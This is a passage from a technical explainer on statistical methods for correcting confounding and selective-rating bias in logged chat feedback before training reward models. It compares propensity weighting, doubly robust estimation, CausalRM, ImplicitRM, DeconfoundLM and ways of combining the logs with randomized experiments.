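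Their example is also from the Women's Health Initiative, where hormones appeared to protect the heart in the observational study and to harm it in the trial. The time since a woman began taking hormones, a hidden variable, explained much of the conflict. With long-term users included, the lower bound for coronary heart disease was 1.22, above the critical value of 1.16, so they flagged the study. When they included only women who had not used hormones before, the bound fell to 1.01, just under a critical value of 1.02. For stroke, the bound stayed above the critical value after the same restriction, which suggests that other confounders remained.

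Applied to the two styles, this method would give a misleading answer. A coin flip chose the style, so the true Γ is 1. But the method attributes the whole gap to confounding, and with unlimited data it would report a Γ of at least 1.29. The critical value would be about 1.60, so the team would not flag the log. That decision is reasonable if the team only wants to know which style is better, since the log correctly favors A. But training a reward model also depends on the size of A's lead, which the log triples in log-odds. The bound is more useful for logs where nearly everyone rates and the main worry is who saw which response.

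### Testing several environments without an experiment

Some teams have years of logs and no experiment from the same period. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) describes a test that needs only observational data from several environments, such as hospitals, schools or, for a chat product, countries. In each environment, the analyst fits one model that predicts the treatment from the recorded variables and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and those variables. The analyst then checks whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across environments more than they would if paired at random.

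The ibuprofen example shows how confounding can produce such a link. If the log omits memory, a larger share of nurses in a country will lead to both more technical answers and higher approval among the people who saw each answer, so the two will rise together across countries.

The test assumes that, without confounding, how people get a treatment and how they respond to it change independently from one environment to the next. It allows the treatment's effect to differ between environments, which the comparisons with an experiment do not. In simulations, adding environments improved detection faster than adding people to each one. Models of the wrong form led to more frequent false alarms. The test also cannot detect a confounder if nothing about the treatment assignment or the confounder varies between environments.

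A chat company is likely to break the independence assumption on purpose. If it introduces friendly endings first in the countries where people like them, the share of style A and its approval will rise together across countries, even with no confounding within any country. Selective rating can also produce this pattern, because a country where satisfied users are especially likely to rate A will have both more ratings of A and higher approval of it. A rejection is therefore a reason to run an experiment, and a pass is a poor substitute for one. The test suits teams with dozens of comparable markets whose product decisions did not follow local taste.

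### How often do adjusted logs match experiments?

Facebook's advertising experiments allow many direct comparisons between observational and experimental estimates. An advertiser's target audience is split at random, and the control group never sees the ad. In the other group, some people see it and some don't, depending on their activity and on automated auctions that favor likely buyers. To get the observational estimate, researchers can ignore the control group and compare the people who saw the ad with those in the same group who didn't, adjusting for recorded variables.

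Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, did this for 15 campaigns. In half of them, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used. Most errors overstated the ad's effect, but some understated it by a lot. The researchers also simulated the unrecorded variable needed to remove the error. For some campaigns, it had to explain more than all the recorded variables together. INFORMS's *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019), the journal publisher's account of the study, mentions that liking for the brand is very hard to measure.

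In the larger follow-up, *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer cover 663 experiments and 1,673 pairs of an experiment and an outcome, such as a page view or a purchase. They used more than 5,000 recorded features per user to adjust with matching, which compares people who were similarly likely to see the ad, and with double machine learning, which combines a model of who sees the ad with a model of who buys.

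| | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the adjusted estimate differed significantly from the experiment | 89% | 75% |
| Median estimated increase in purchases and similar final outcomes (experiment: 5%) | 64% | 24% |

Some of the remaining 25% may not be matches either, but estimates too noisy to tell apart from the experiment. Adjustment did help, since either method came closer to the experiment than the raw comparison did in about four out of five pairs, and double machine learning removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models, because the platform does not keep the auction details that determined who saw an ad.

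These failure rates don't transfer directly to chat feedback. A chat log has one advantage, because the language model draws its response at random given the input. A team that stores the whole input has the equivalent of the auction details that Facebook discards. A team that stores only the last prompt and a user profile is closer to Facebook's situation, and thousands of profile features may not make up for the missing input.

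Chat feedback is worse in another respect because it involves selective rating, which the Facebook studies don't. Code on the advertiser's website records purchases automatically, whether or not the buyer has an opinion to share. Adjusting a chat log perfectly for who saw which response would still leave the entire gap in the two-style example.

A company that regularly runs A/B tests can build its own version of this comparison. Whenever a test compares two kinds of response that also appear in the log, the team can add solicited ratings, compute the adjusted log contrast before looking at the experiment's result, and store both. After a few dozen pairs, the team will know how large the log's errors usually are and which kinds of response they affect.

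## Correcting the log from recorded variables

A team whose log fails the comparison with an experiment still has a lot of feedback, and may not be able to afford much more. The cheapest correction uses only the variables already recorded in the log. It works when those variables explain who saw which response and who rated it. They aren't enough when satisfaction itself affects the decision to rate, as with styles A and B. Methods that try to correct for this need assumptions that the team can't confirm from the log.

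### Giving rare ratings more weight

Suppose 100,000 people read a response, half on computers and half on phones. It satisfies 80% of the computer users and 40% of the phone users, or 60% overall. Computer users rate it 3% of the time and phone users 1%, whether or not they like it. The log then has 1,500 ratings from computers, including 1,200 thumbs-up, and 500 from phones, including 200 thumbs-up. Approval among raters is 70% instead of 60% because computer users left most of the ratings.

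The inverse-propensity weights from the earlier test can correct this too. Each rating counts 1/π times, where π is now the probability that a user leaves a rating, so each computer rating counts 33.3 times and each phone rating 100 times. The weighted thumbs-up then represent 40,000 satisfied computer users and 20,000 satisfied phone users, which gives the correct 60%.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used these weights to train recommender systems. A reward model can use them the same way. The team wants a low average loss over all N messages, but it can only compute the loss ℓᵢ for messages with a rating. The weighted estimate is

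(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the rated messages.

This estimate is unbiased if every message had some chance of being rated and the propensities are correct, including any dependence on the rating itself. Weighting can't help if the phone app has no thumbs buttons, because messages there have no chance of being rated.

If the log stores the contents of memory, the team can also weight the training loss with the ibuprofen example's weights of 1.25 and 5, which correct for who saw which response. The reward model then learns that the plain answer is better, even though its input doesn't identify the nurses. If users also choose whether to rate, each rating's weight is 1 divided by the product of two propensities, one for seeing the response and one for rating it.

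Weighting makes estimates noisier because a few ratings have a large influence. A common approximation for the effective number of ratings is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each rating's weight. In the device example, the 2,000 ratings are equivalent to about 1,500 equally weighted ones. Very small propensities make the noise much worse, and Schnabel and colleagues' error bound suggests that deliberately overestimating them can help, because it reduces noise in exchange for some bias.

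### How well weighting worked for songs and coats

Selection can make a bad model look better than a good one. Schnabel and colleagues filled in every missing entry in a table of movie ratings, then revealed about 5% of the ratings, favoring high ones. They compared two artificial sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star movies, and the second wrongly predicted five stars for some four-star movies. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but on the revealed ratings the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the ranking. Weighting each revealed rating by the inverse of its probability of being revealed gave estimates of 0.102 and 0.026, which matched the true errors.

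They also trained models on two real datasets and tested them on randomly assigned items. One was the Yahoo song data that Marlin and Zemel used. For the other, 290 online workers shopped for a coat in a simulated store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random.

| | Songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error without weights | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Mean squared error with weights | 0.989 | 1.093 |
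| Source of the propensities | The rating itself, plus a small random sample | Recorded traits of the shopper and the coat |

Weighting cut the error by 48% for songs but only 9% for coats. The song propensities depended on how many stars the listener gave, and the researchers could estimate them only because they had set aside 5% of the randomly assigned ratings. For coats, they used a logistic regression on recorded variables such as age group, location, coat type and whether the store promoted the coat. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the random sample, but the coat result is the better guide for a team that has only recorded variables.

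### Adding a model of the missing ratings

A team can also predict how the people who didn't rate would have judged the response. The doubly robust method combines these predictions with the weights. If ℓ̂ᵢ is the predicted loss for message i, and Oᵢ is 1 if the user rated it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [ℓ̂ᵢ + Oᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ) / πᵢ], summed over all messages.

The method makes a prediction for every message, then uses the rated messages to estimate and remove the average prediction error. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* that the resulting estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

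The table applies the formula to approval in the device example, using the thumbs-up value in place of the loss.

| Predicted approval (computer, phone) | Propensity used (computer, phone) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40% (right) | 3%, 1% (right) | 60% |
| 80%, 40% (right) | 2%, 2% (wrong) | 60% |
| 70%, 70% (wrong) | 3%, 1% (right) | 60% |
| 70%, 70% (wrong) | 2%, 2% (wrong) | 70% |

In the third row, the prediction of 70% is too low for computer users and too high for phone users. The weighted corrections are +5 and −15 points, which bring the estimate down to 60%. In the last row, the two errors get equal weight and cancel, so the estimate stays at 70%.

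Needing only one of the two models to be correct helps when a team has recorded the right variables but doesn't know the right formula for one of the models. It helps much less when a variable is missing, because then both models are likely to be wrong.

### Why weighting doesn't help with styles A and B

Users rate 2.2% of style A messages and 1.55% of style B messages. If the team uses these rates as propensities, each rating of A gets a weight of 45.5 and each rating of B a weight of 64.5. These weights change how much each style counts in training but not the share of thumbs-up within either style, so approval stays at 81.8% for A and 71.0% for B. The gap in log-odds also stays at 0.61, about three times the true gap.

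Schnabel and colleagues derive the error caused by a wrong propensity. In their formula, each kind of case counts π/π̂ times as much as it should, where π is the true propensity and π̂ is the one the team used, here 2.2%. Satisfied readers of A rate 3% of the time, so they count 3/2.2 = 1.36 times as much as they should. Dissatisfied readers rate 1% of the time, so they count 1/2.2 = 0.45 times as much as they should. Multiplying the true satisfaction rate of 60% by 3/2.2 gives the estimate of 81.8%.

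Weighting each thumbs-up on A by 33.3 and each thumbs-down by 100 would work, turning 1,800 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down into 60,000 and 40,000. To find these weights, the team would need to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate, which it cannot learn from the thumbs alone.

The doubly robust method fails too. A model trained on the users who rated A predicts 81.8% approval for everyone who saw A. Its average error on those users is zero, so the method adds no correction and the estimate stays at 81.8%.

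Standard checks on the propensities wouldn't reveal the problem. *Unified Minimax Optimization Framework for Propensity Score Estimation in Debiased Recommendation* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates propensity methods on bias, variance, calibration and balance, and finds that doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the others. Calibration means that about 2% of the messages with a predicted propensity of 2% get a rating. Balance means that weighting gives the rated messages the same mix of recorded variables as the rest. The propensities of 2.2% and 1.55% are perfectly calibrated, and they would balance every recorded variable if none of them affected rating within a style. Measuring the bias would require knowing how the people who didn't rate felt.

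Adjusting for recorded variables can still remove part of a rating offset. If the people who like A are also people who rate everything, the team can record how often each user rated in the past and include that in the propensity. This doesn't work for someone who rarely rates responses except those with the friendly ending.

### Correcting wrong labels: CausalRM

A user who likes a response may click thumbs-down by accident, and a user who dislikes it may click thumbs-up out of politeness. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, train reward models on feedback from ordinary use, with a "noise-aware" loss for such errors and propensity weights for the choice to give feedback. (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses the name CausalRM for a different method, which tries to separate the features that should determine the reward from incidental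 ones such as length.)

Li and colleagues had already combined a noise-corrected loss with propensity weights for recommender systems. Let ρ₀₁ be the share of satisfied raters who click thumbs-down and ρ₁₀ the share of dissatisfied raters who click thumbs-up. The corrected loss for a thumbs-up is

[(1 − ρ₁₀) × ℓ(up) − ρ₀₁ × ℓ(down)] / (1 − ρ₀₁ − ρ₁₀),

where ℓ(up) and ℓ(down) are the ordinary losses for the two labels. The formula for a thumbs-down swaps the labels and the two error rates. With ρ₀₁ at 10% and ρ₁₀ at 20%, a thumbs-up counts as 1.14 thumbs-up minus 0.14 thumbs-down. A response that satisfies 60% of raters would get 62% thumbs-up at these error rates, and training with the corrected loss would bring the estimate back to 60%.

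The team also needs to know the error rates. Li and colleagues assume "weak separability", meaning that some cases are certain to be positive and others certain to be negative. If a response is certain to satisfy its reader, any thumbs-down must be an error. The highest predicted rate of thumbs-up therefore equals 1 − ρ₀₁, and the lowest equals ρ₁₀. They argue that the assumption is easy to satisfy because it requires only one fully reliable example of each kind among thousands of ratings. But estimating a rate takes many ratings of similar cases, and a predicted maximum from a single unusual prompt could be badly wrong.

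Correcting labels doesn't help with styles A and B, because every thumbs rating is accurate and the error comes from which users clicked. CausalRM's propensity weights are meant to correct for this, but if the propensity depends only on the prompt and the response, they leave approval at 81.8% and 71.0%, respectively.

### Sorting silent users into groups: ImplicitRM

Some logs have no negative ratings at all, only actions such as copying a response. For these, Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, which builds on their model of a copy as the product of liking a response and acting on it. This gives four groups of users:

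| Group | Likes the response | Acts | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Every copy comes from the positive and active group, but a response without a copy could come from any of the other three. ImplicitRM estimates the odds with two small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. One network predicts the probability q that the user likes the response, and the other predicts the probability t that the user acts. For an uncopied response, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

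w = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

For a copied response, w is 1. The first network then trains on the loss −w log q − (1 − w) log(1 − q), which treats an uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked. The second network trains in the same way on the probability that the user acted. The algorithm recomputes the group probabilities and repeats.

ImplicitRM is the correction that did better than the naive method in Wang and colleagues' simulations with labeled datasets, mentioned earlier. The table adds results for the standard corrections on two of those datasets. It reports R², the share of the variance in the true labels that a model explains.

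| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied responses as disliked | 0.554 | 0.118 |
| The same, with inverse-propensity weights | 0.591 | 0.055 |
| The same, with the doubly robust method | 0.501 | 0.103 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.787 | 0.311 |

PKU-SafeRLHF contains harmfulness labels for responses, and HelpSteer contains helpfulness ratings. The standard corrections did little or made things worse because they still treated every response that users didn't copy as disliked. Freezing the second network lowered ImplicitRM's R² on PKU-SafeRLHF to 0.646.

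The researchers also used the reward models to train language models to be safer, then had another language model judge their responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the judge rated 84% of responses safe after training with the naive reward model, 91% with the best competing one and 93% with ImplicitRM.

These results provide little evidence about selective feedback, because every liked response in the simulation had the same chance of a positive label, whereas in the two-style example satisfied users act more often after A than after B. The chance was equal because the researchers hid or restored positive labels at random until a chosen share of liked responses had one. Before that step, according to the paper's appendix, a user acted with probability 1 after a response they liked and 0.5 after one they disliked. This conflicts with the derivation,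 which assumes that acting doesn't depend on liking given the prompt and response, but it doesn't affect the data, since a disliked response never gets a copy whether or not the user acts.

When the chances are equal, responses that more people like also get more copies, so a naive model with enough data ranks them correctly. Its only error is scoring them too low, which reduces R². Suppose users like half of all responses, a model can tell exactly which ones, and half of the liked ones have a label. The naive model predicts 0.5 for each liked response and 0 for the others, so its R² is 0.50. Taking the square root of each prediction raises R² to 0.83 without changing the ranking.

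Correcting the scale has some value for a reward model. If satisfied users copied A and B at the same 3% rate, the naive model would learn a log-odds gap of 0.09 instead of 0.20. But this error differs from the one selective feedback causes when users act more readily on some responses than on others.

### Can copies reveal how many people were satisfied?

Suppose users copy 1.8% of responses in style A. Style A might satisfy 60% of users, 3% of whom copy the response, or it might satisfy 90%, 2% of whom copy it. The log depends only on the product of these two rates, so it fits both explanations equally well. This is an identification problem, so even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't settle the question.

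ImplicitRM's algorithm doesn't avoid this problem. If it starts by assuming that users liked 60% of responses and copied 3% of the ones they liked, it calculates that they liked 59.3% of the uncopied responses. Adding the copied ones gives 60% again. If it starts from 90% and 2% instead, it calculates 89.8% for the uncopied responses and returns to 90%.

Liking and acting are also interchangeable in the calculation, so swapping the two networks' outputs would fit the log just as well. If both estimates start at 50% and the team updates them for style A alone, both end at 13.4%, the square root of style A's 1.8% copy rate. For style B, which has a copy rate of 1.1%, both end at 10.5%. The gap between the styles is then 0.28 in log-odds. The naive method gives 0.50, and the true gap is 0.20.

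This apparent improvement happens only because the method attributes half of the difference in copying to satisfaction and half to willingness to act. If satisfied users of both styles acted 3% of the time, the same calculation would give a gap of 0.05, further from the truth than the naive method's 0.09. Real networks share what they learn between prompts, so they won't split the difference exactly in half. The split will depend on their starting weights and architecture, and nothing in the log shows whether it is right.

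Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But calculating those probabilities requires q, which the reward model is supposed to learn. The theorem therefore shows that a correct answer is consistent with the method, but not that the method will find it.

Additional assumptions could justify the method. For example, one could assume that satisfied users copy every response to a certain kind of task at the same rate, and that some responses satisfy nearly everyone. The highest copy rate for that task would then be approximately the rate at which satisfied users copy. If the highest rate is 3%, A's rate of 1.8% implies 60% satisfaction, which is correct. But B's rate of 1.1% implies 37% satisfaction when the true figure is 55%, because B's satisfied users copy only 2% of the time.

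The team could also assume that different variables affect liking and acting. If the device affected only whether people copy, and the style affected only whether they are satisfied, the team could divide the copy rates of A and B on the same device to get the ratio of their satisfaction rates. Here that gives 1.64, but the true ratio is 1.09, because the friendly ending also affects willingness to act. To justify this assumption, the team has to argue that the responses it compares are equally easy and useful to copy, which is more plausible for two correct versions of a function than for a function and a joke.

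It is safer to measure how willingness to rate depends on satisfaction, using a small randomized sample. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes how recommender researchers have used such samples to correct propensity models.

### Subtracting a known confounder: DeconfoundLM

Sometimes the team knows what is distorting its data and has recorded it. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of answers on Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, which score higher on Mondays than on Fridays. Questions and their page views follow the same weekly pattern, so the cause is probably the number of visitors rather than the quality of the writing.

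Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a language model to prefer higher-scoring answers. The word "Happy" appeared in 13.7% of responses from a model trained only to imitate the answers, about the share of Mondays in a week. After training on the scores, it appeared in 21.2%, because the site is busy on Mondays and answers posted then tend to score higher.

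Confounded data can still be useful. The news site Upworthy ran A/B tests of its headlines. Loghmani trained one model on the test results and another on a version of the data that kept one random headline from each test, as an ordinary log would. The first model predicted which of two headlines got more clicks with an AUC of 0.82, and the second with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second model was trained on only about 26% as many headlines, so confounding may not explain the whole difference.

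The best strength for regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting fine detail, was 18,000 in the Upworthy study when measured on held-out log entries, but 50,000 when measured on the A/B tests. The log entries had the same monthly ups and downs as the training data, so learning those ups and downs improved a model's score on the held-out entries.

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that

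outcome = effect of the text and its context + effect of the recorded confounders + noise.

One way to correct the log is to estimate the confounders' effect, subtract it from each outcome, and train the reward model on the remainder. Loghmani estimates that effect with an instrumental variable, which is a variable that changes the confounders but has no other connection with the outcome.

Loghmani tested this on simulated scores for sports headlines. Each score was the headline's sentiment, plus 0.1 times the popularity of its topic, plus noise. Popularity depended partly on the team's region, which could serve as an instrument in this setup. On average, East Coast teams are 2 points more popular than West Coast teams and their headlines score 0.2 higher, so each point of popularity adds 0.1 to the score. The reward model then trains on the score minus 0.1 times popularity.

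In the harder of two versions, sad headlines were also more popular. Each one-unit increase in sentiment lowered popularity by 10.5, which reduced the score by 1.05, slightly more than the direct benefit. The table shows the average sentiment of the headlines that language models wrote after training on each reward.

| Reward | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Sad headlines more popular |
|---|---|---|
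| Raw score | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Giving the reward model popularity as an input almost solved the easier version but barely helped with the harder one, probably because popularity and sentiment were so closely correlated that the model couldn't separate their effects on the score. DeconfoundLM worked in both versions, but the simulation exactly matched its assumptions that the confounder is additive and recorded in the data.

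A feedback log may not meet those assumptions. In the ibuprofen example, being a nurse raises approval of the technical answer by 40 points and of the plain one by 20, so no single subtraction is right for both. Propensity weighting doesn't require additive effects. It can also be hard to tell whether a variable is purely a confounder. Loghmani notes that Upworthy's click rates may have changed from month to month partly because its editors changed. If so, subtracting the monthly average would remove some of the effect of better headlines.

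## Correcting the log with a small randomized sample

A few thousand randomized ratings are usually too few to train a reward model, but they may be enough to correct one trained on the log if the log's error follows a simpler pattern than people's preferences do.

### Fitting the log's error

Kallus, Puli and Shalit develop this idea in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*. For people with recorded variables x, let τ(x) be the true effect of a treatment and ω(x) the contrast in the observational data. The difference between them,

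η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x),

is the correction the observational data need. The method estimates it in three steps:

1. Fit ω̂(x) on the large observational dataset, using any method that predicts effects from recorded variables.
2. Give each person in the experiment a score that equals the true effect on average. If a coin flip chose the treatment, the score is 2Y for treated people and −2Y for everyone else, where Y is the outcome.
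3. Subtract ω̂(x) from each score and fit a linear function of x to what remains, by choosing the θ that minimizes Σ (scoreᵢ − ω̂(xᵢ) − θᵀxᵢ)².

The corrected effect is τ̂(x) = ω̂(x) + θ̂ᵀx. The individual scores are very noisy, but the linear correction θ̂ᵀx has few coefficients, so a small experiment is enough to estimate them.

The method assumes η has a simple form, such as a linear one. This is weaker than assuming unconfoundedness, which requires η to be zero everywhere. The observational data must also include every kind of person in the experiment, and the experiment must be varied enough to determine each coefficient. Finally, taking part in the experiment must not change how people respond. A feedback request could violate this condition by making users judge more kindly.

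When these conditions hold, the correction also works for people unlike those in the experiment. In one simulation, the observational data covered values of x from −3 to 3, but the experiment covered only −1 to 1. The true effect was 1 + 2x + 0.75x², and the observational contrast overstated it by x. At x = 3, the true effect is 13.75 and the observational contrast is 16.75. Fitting a straight line to the effect between −1 and 1 would give a prediction of 7.25 at x = 3, because the line leaves out the squared term. The error is linear in x, so a line fitted to it over the same range can be extended to x = 3 and subtracted from the observational contrast to recover 13.75.

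Kallus and colleagues also tested the method on 4,218 first-graders from the Tennessee class-size experiment. Their experimental sample was a random 10% to 50% of the pupils in rural and inner-city schools. The confounded dataset contained the remaining pupils and those from urban and suburban schools, except that the researchers removed the higher-scoring half of the small-class pupils and hid the school's location. They then predicted the effect of small classes for pupils outside the experimental sample, including the ones they had removed. The two-step method was consistently more accurate than models trained on either dataset alone, and it improved as the experimental sample grew. (The paper plots the errors without listing them.)

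Removing the higher scorers should lower the small-class average by a similar amount for most kinds of pupils, because their recorded traits explain only a small part of their scores. Adding one constant would therefore correct most of the error, which made this a favorable test.

### Subtracting the rating offset

The following adaptation to reward models is a proposal, and Kallus and colleagues did not test it. It fits the error in log-odds instead of percentage points, because the log-odds error from selective rating stays the same when satisfaction changes but rating rates do not. With styles A and B, the log overstates A's lead by 5.9 points. If both styles satisfied 90% of users and the rating rates stayed the same, the log would show 96.4% approval for A and 94.7% for B, an error of 1.7 points. In log-odds, the error is 0.41 in both cases.

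The team first trains a reward model on the log. Its score s(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x estimates the true log-odds of satisfaction plus the rating offset. The team then freezes this model, collects solicited ratings on randomly assigned responses, and fits

P(thumbs-up) = σ(s(x, y) − θᵀφ(x, y))

to those ratings by minimizing the binary cross-entropy. Here φ(x, y) is a short list of features that might affect the offset, including a constant. The corrected reward is s(x, y) − θᵀφ(x, y).

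For the two styles, a constant and an indicator for the friendly ending are enough for φ. The constant's coefficient is 0.69, which is B's offset, and the friendly ending adds 0.41 for A. Subtracting that 0.41 from A's lead of 0.61 in the log recovers the true lead of 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.06 from 2,000 answers per style.

The experiment alone would give the same estimate with the same standard error:

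corrected lead = log lead − (log lead − experimental lead) = experimental lead.

So a team that only wants to compare A and B gains nothing from the log.

The fitted correction accounts for both confounding and selective rating if they depend on the features in φ. In the ibuprofen example, one coefficient for technical answers would restore the plain answer's lead. But any bias in the solicited ratings carries over to the reward. If satisfied users respond more often than dissatisfied ones, at the rates assumed earlier for requests without a reward, the corrected lead would be 0.31 instead of 0.20.

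### When the log adds information

Suppose a response may or may not have a friendly ending, bullet points, a worked example, a warning and a follow-up question, giving 32 kinds of response. Satisfaction depends on the whole combination, so each kind needs its own score, but the rating offset depends only on the friendly ending. The team has 4,000 solicited answers, or 125 per kind, and 50,000 log ratings, or about 1,560 per kind.

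| Difference in log-odds between two kinds of response | Standard error, experiment alone | Standard error, corrected log |
|---|---|---|
| With and without the friendly ending, otherwise the same | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Same ending, but different in other ways | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

The log helps because all 4,000 solicited answers contribute to one offset coefficient, while the log ratings determine the other differences. Without the log, the team would need about 24,000 solicited answers to match the 0.11. When two kinds have the same ending, their offsets cancel and the log needs no correction.

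The advantage disappears if the offset is as complicated as the reward. If each of the 32 kinds had its own offset, the correction would give the same results as 32 small experiments.

A correction that is too simple does not remove all the bias. Suppose satisfied users often copy a worked example and leave without rating, which lowers the offset by 0.3. If φ omits worked examples, the reward model will score every response containing one too low by 0.3, however large the log is. Including the feature takes little data, since 2,000 answers for responses with a worked example and 2,000 for responses without one would give its coefficient a standard error of about 0.07. The team should also set aside some solicited answers and keep a correction only if it improves predictions on them.

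### Discard, pool or weight the log?

A team could also just add the solicited ratings to its training data. With 2,000 solicited answers and 25,000 log ratings per style, this lowers A's learned lead only from 0.61 to 0.56, because the log ratings far outnumber the solicited ones. Discarding the log is safe but leaves the team with the experiment's larger standard errors.

Liu and Xie suggest that the observational data can be combined with the trial when their test does not reject. Yang, Zeng and Wang (2020) develop a full method of this kind in *Elastic Integrative Analysis of Randomized Trial and Real-World Data*. It pools the two sources if a test finds no significant conflict and otherwise uses only the trial. The test's rejection threshold is chosen from the data.

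Pooling after a test works well if the log's error is either negligible or large enough to detect, but not if the error is moderate. Suppose the log overstates A's lead by 0.15 in log-odds, and the team has the same amount of data as before. The test misses this error about 40% of the time. When it does, the team pools the data and gives the log 90% of the weight because it is more precise. The pooled estimate of A's lead then averages 0.34, while the true lead is 0.20, and the 95% interval of about ±0.04 almost never contains the true value.

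The estimate is biased even when the test rejects and the team uses only the experiment. The test is more likely to reject when the experiment happens to underestimate A's lead, so estimates after a rejection average 0.17.

Instead of choosing between all and nothing, a team can weight the log by its estimated error. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, propose a simple version. When the two sources are independent, the log's weight is

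w = s²_exp / (gap² + s²_exp + s²_log),

where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and each s is a standard error. The combined estimate is w times the log's estimate plus 1 − w times the experiment's. If the two agree exactly, the log gets 90% of the weight in this example. With the actual gap of 0.41, it gets 2%.

The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method's estimate of A's lead, for 2,000 solicited answers and 25,000 log ratings per style.

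| Method | Log correct | Log off by 0.15 | Log off by 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the experiment alone | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Always pool | 0.020 | 0.136 | 0.365 |
| Pool if the test does not reject at 5% | 0.038 | 0.097 | 0.064 |
| Weight by the estimated error | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.066 |

Weighting loses some of the benefit of a good log but does much less harm when the log is moderately wrong. In this example, weighting stops being worthwhile once the log is off by more than about 0.10.

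Oberst and colleagues explain that for a single contrast, no method can beat the experiment at every level of bias in the log. To decide how far to trust the log, the team must estimate that bias, and the estimate is at least as noisy as the experiment. When Oberst and colleagues simulated several published methods, their simple weighting tolerated more bias than the others before becoming worse than the experiment alone. In one typical setting, most methods did worst when the bias was three to five times the experiment's standard error.

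### Better estimates, misleading intervals

Combining logged data with a randomized sample can make an estimate more accurate but its confidence interval unreliable. Yang and colleagues simulated trials of about 300 people alongside 1,000 observational cases, with increasingly strong hidden confounding. At one intermediate strength, always pooling the data gave a mean squared error 26% as large as that of the trial alone, but the pooled 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 20% of the time. With stronger confounding, that share fell to zero and the pooled estimate became less accurate than the trial's.

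The usual confidence intervals are still invalid after testing for bias. Yang and colleagues show that the ordinary bootstrap fails because the estimate jumps when the test result changes, and they note that using separate data for the test and the estimate does not solve the problem. They construct wider intervals that allow for a range of undetected biases. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value between 91% and 97% of the time.

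The difference matters in their study of chemotherapy after surgery for early-stage lung cancer, which combined a trial of 319 patients with about 15,000 registry records. The test showed no significant conflict, so they pooled the data and estimated that chemotherapy lowered the risk of recurrence by 7.6 percentage points. The standard error was 0.8 points if they ignored the test and 2.0 points if they allowed for it, compared with 5.4 for the trial alone. If they had ignored the test, they would also have concluded that patients with larger tumors benefited significantly more, but that result was not significant with the wider intervals.

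Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) prove in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* that this limitation is general. An estimate can gain nearly all the available accuracy from observational data even when nobody knows how biased the data are, but a confidence interval generally can't be narrowed to match unless researchers have strong prior knowledge that the bias is small. A team can therefore use the log to improve its estimate of A's lead, but it should be wary of reporting a much narrower interval than the experiment alone supports.

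### Sharing strength across many contrasts

Combining the log with a randomized sample is more promising when a team estimates many contrasts at once. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (*Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, 2020) move every experimental estimate toward its observational counterpart by the same fraction. They estimate that fraction from the gaps between all the paired estimates, so noise in any one gap affects it less. They prove that, under conditions on the variances, the total expected error is lower than with the experiment alone, however biased the observational data are. The guarantee requires at least four contrasts and covers only their total error, so individual estimates can get worse.

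Shrinkage makes less use of the log than the offset correction does. In the example with 32 kinds of response, the log overstates all 16 comparisons with and without the friendly ending by 0.41. Shrinkage with the best common fraction, 28%, lowers the typical error from 0.26 to 0.22. The offset correction lowers it to 0.11 because it estimates and removes the shared error. Shrinkage accounts for the size of the log's errors but not their pattern. It is safer when the team has no good theory of what determines the offset.

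Rosenman and colleagues also suggest checking whether the chosen fraction is plausible by calculating how much hidden confounding would justify it. They advise caution if that amount is implausibly small. A team can also set the log's weight from the largest error it considers likely. In the two-style example, if the team thinks the log could be off by up to 0.18 in log-odds, the formula from Oberst and colleagues gives the log a weight of 11%, even if the observed gap is zero.

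A team that already has its log can plan the experiment around it. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) describes how to choose a design that complements a completed observational study. For the offset correction, it makes sense to collect similar numbers of solicited answers with and without each feature that might affect the offset.

### Recommender systems with a few random ratings

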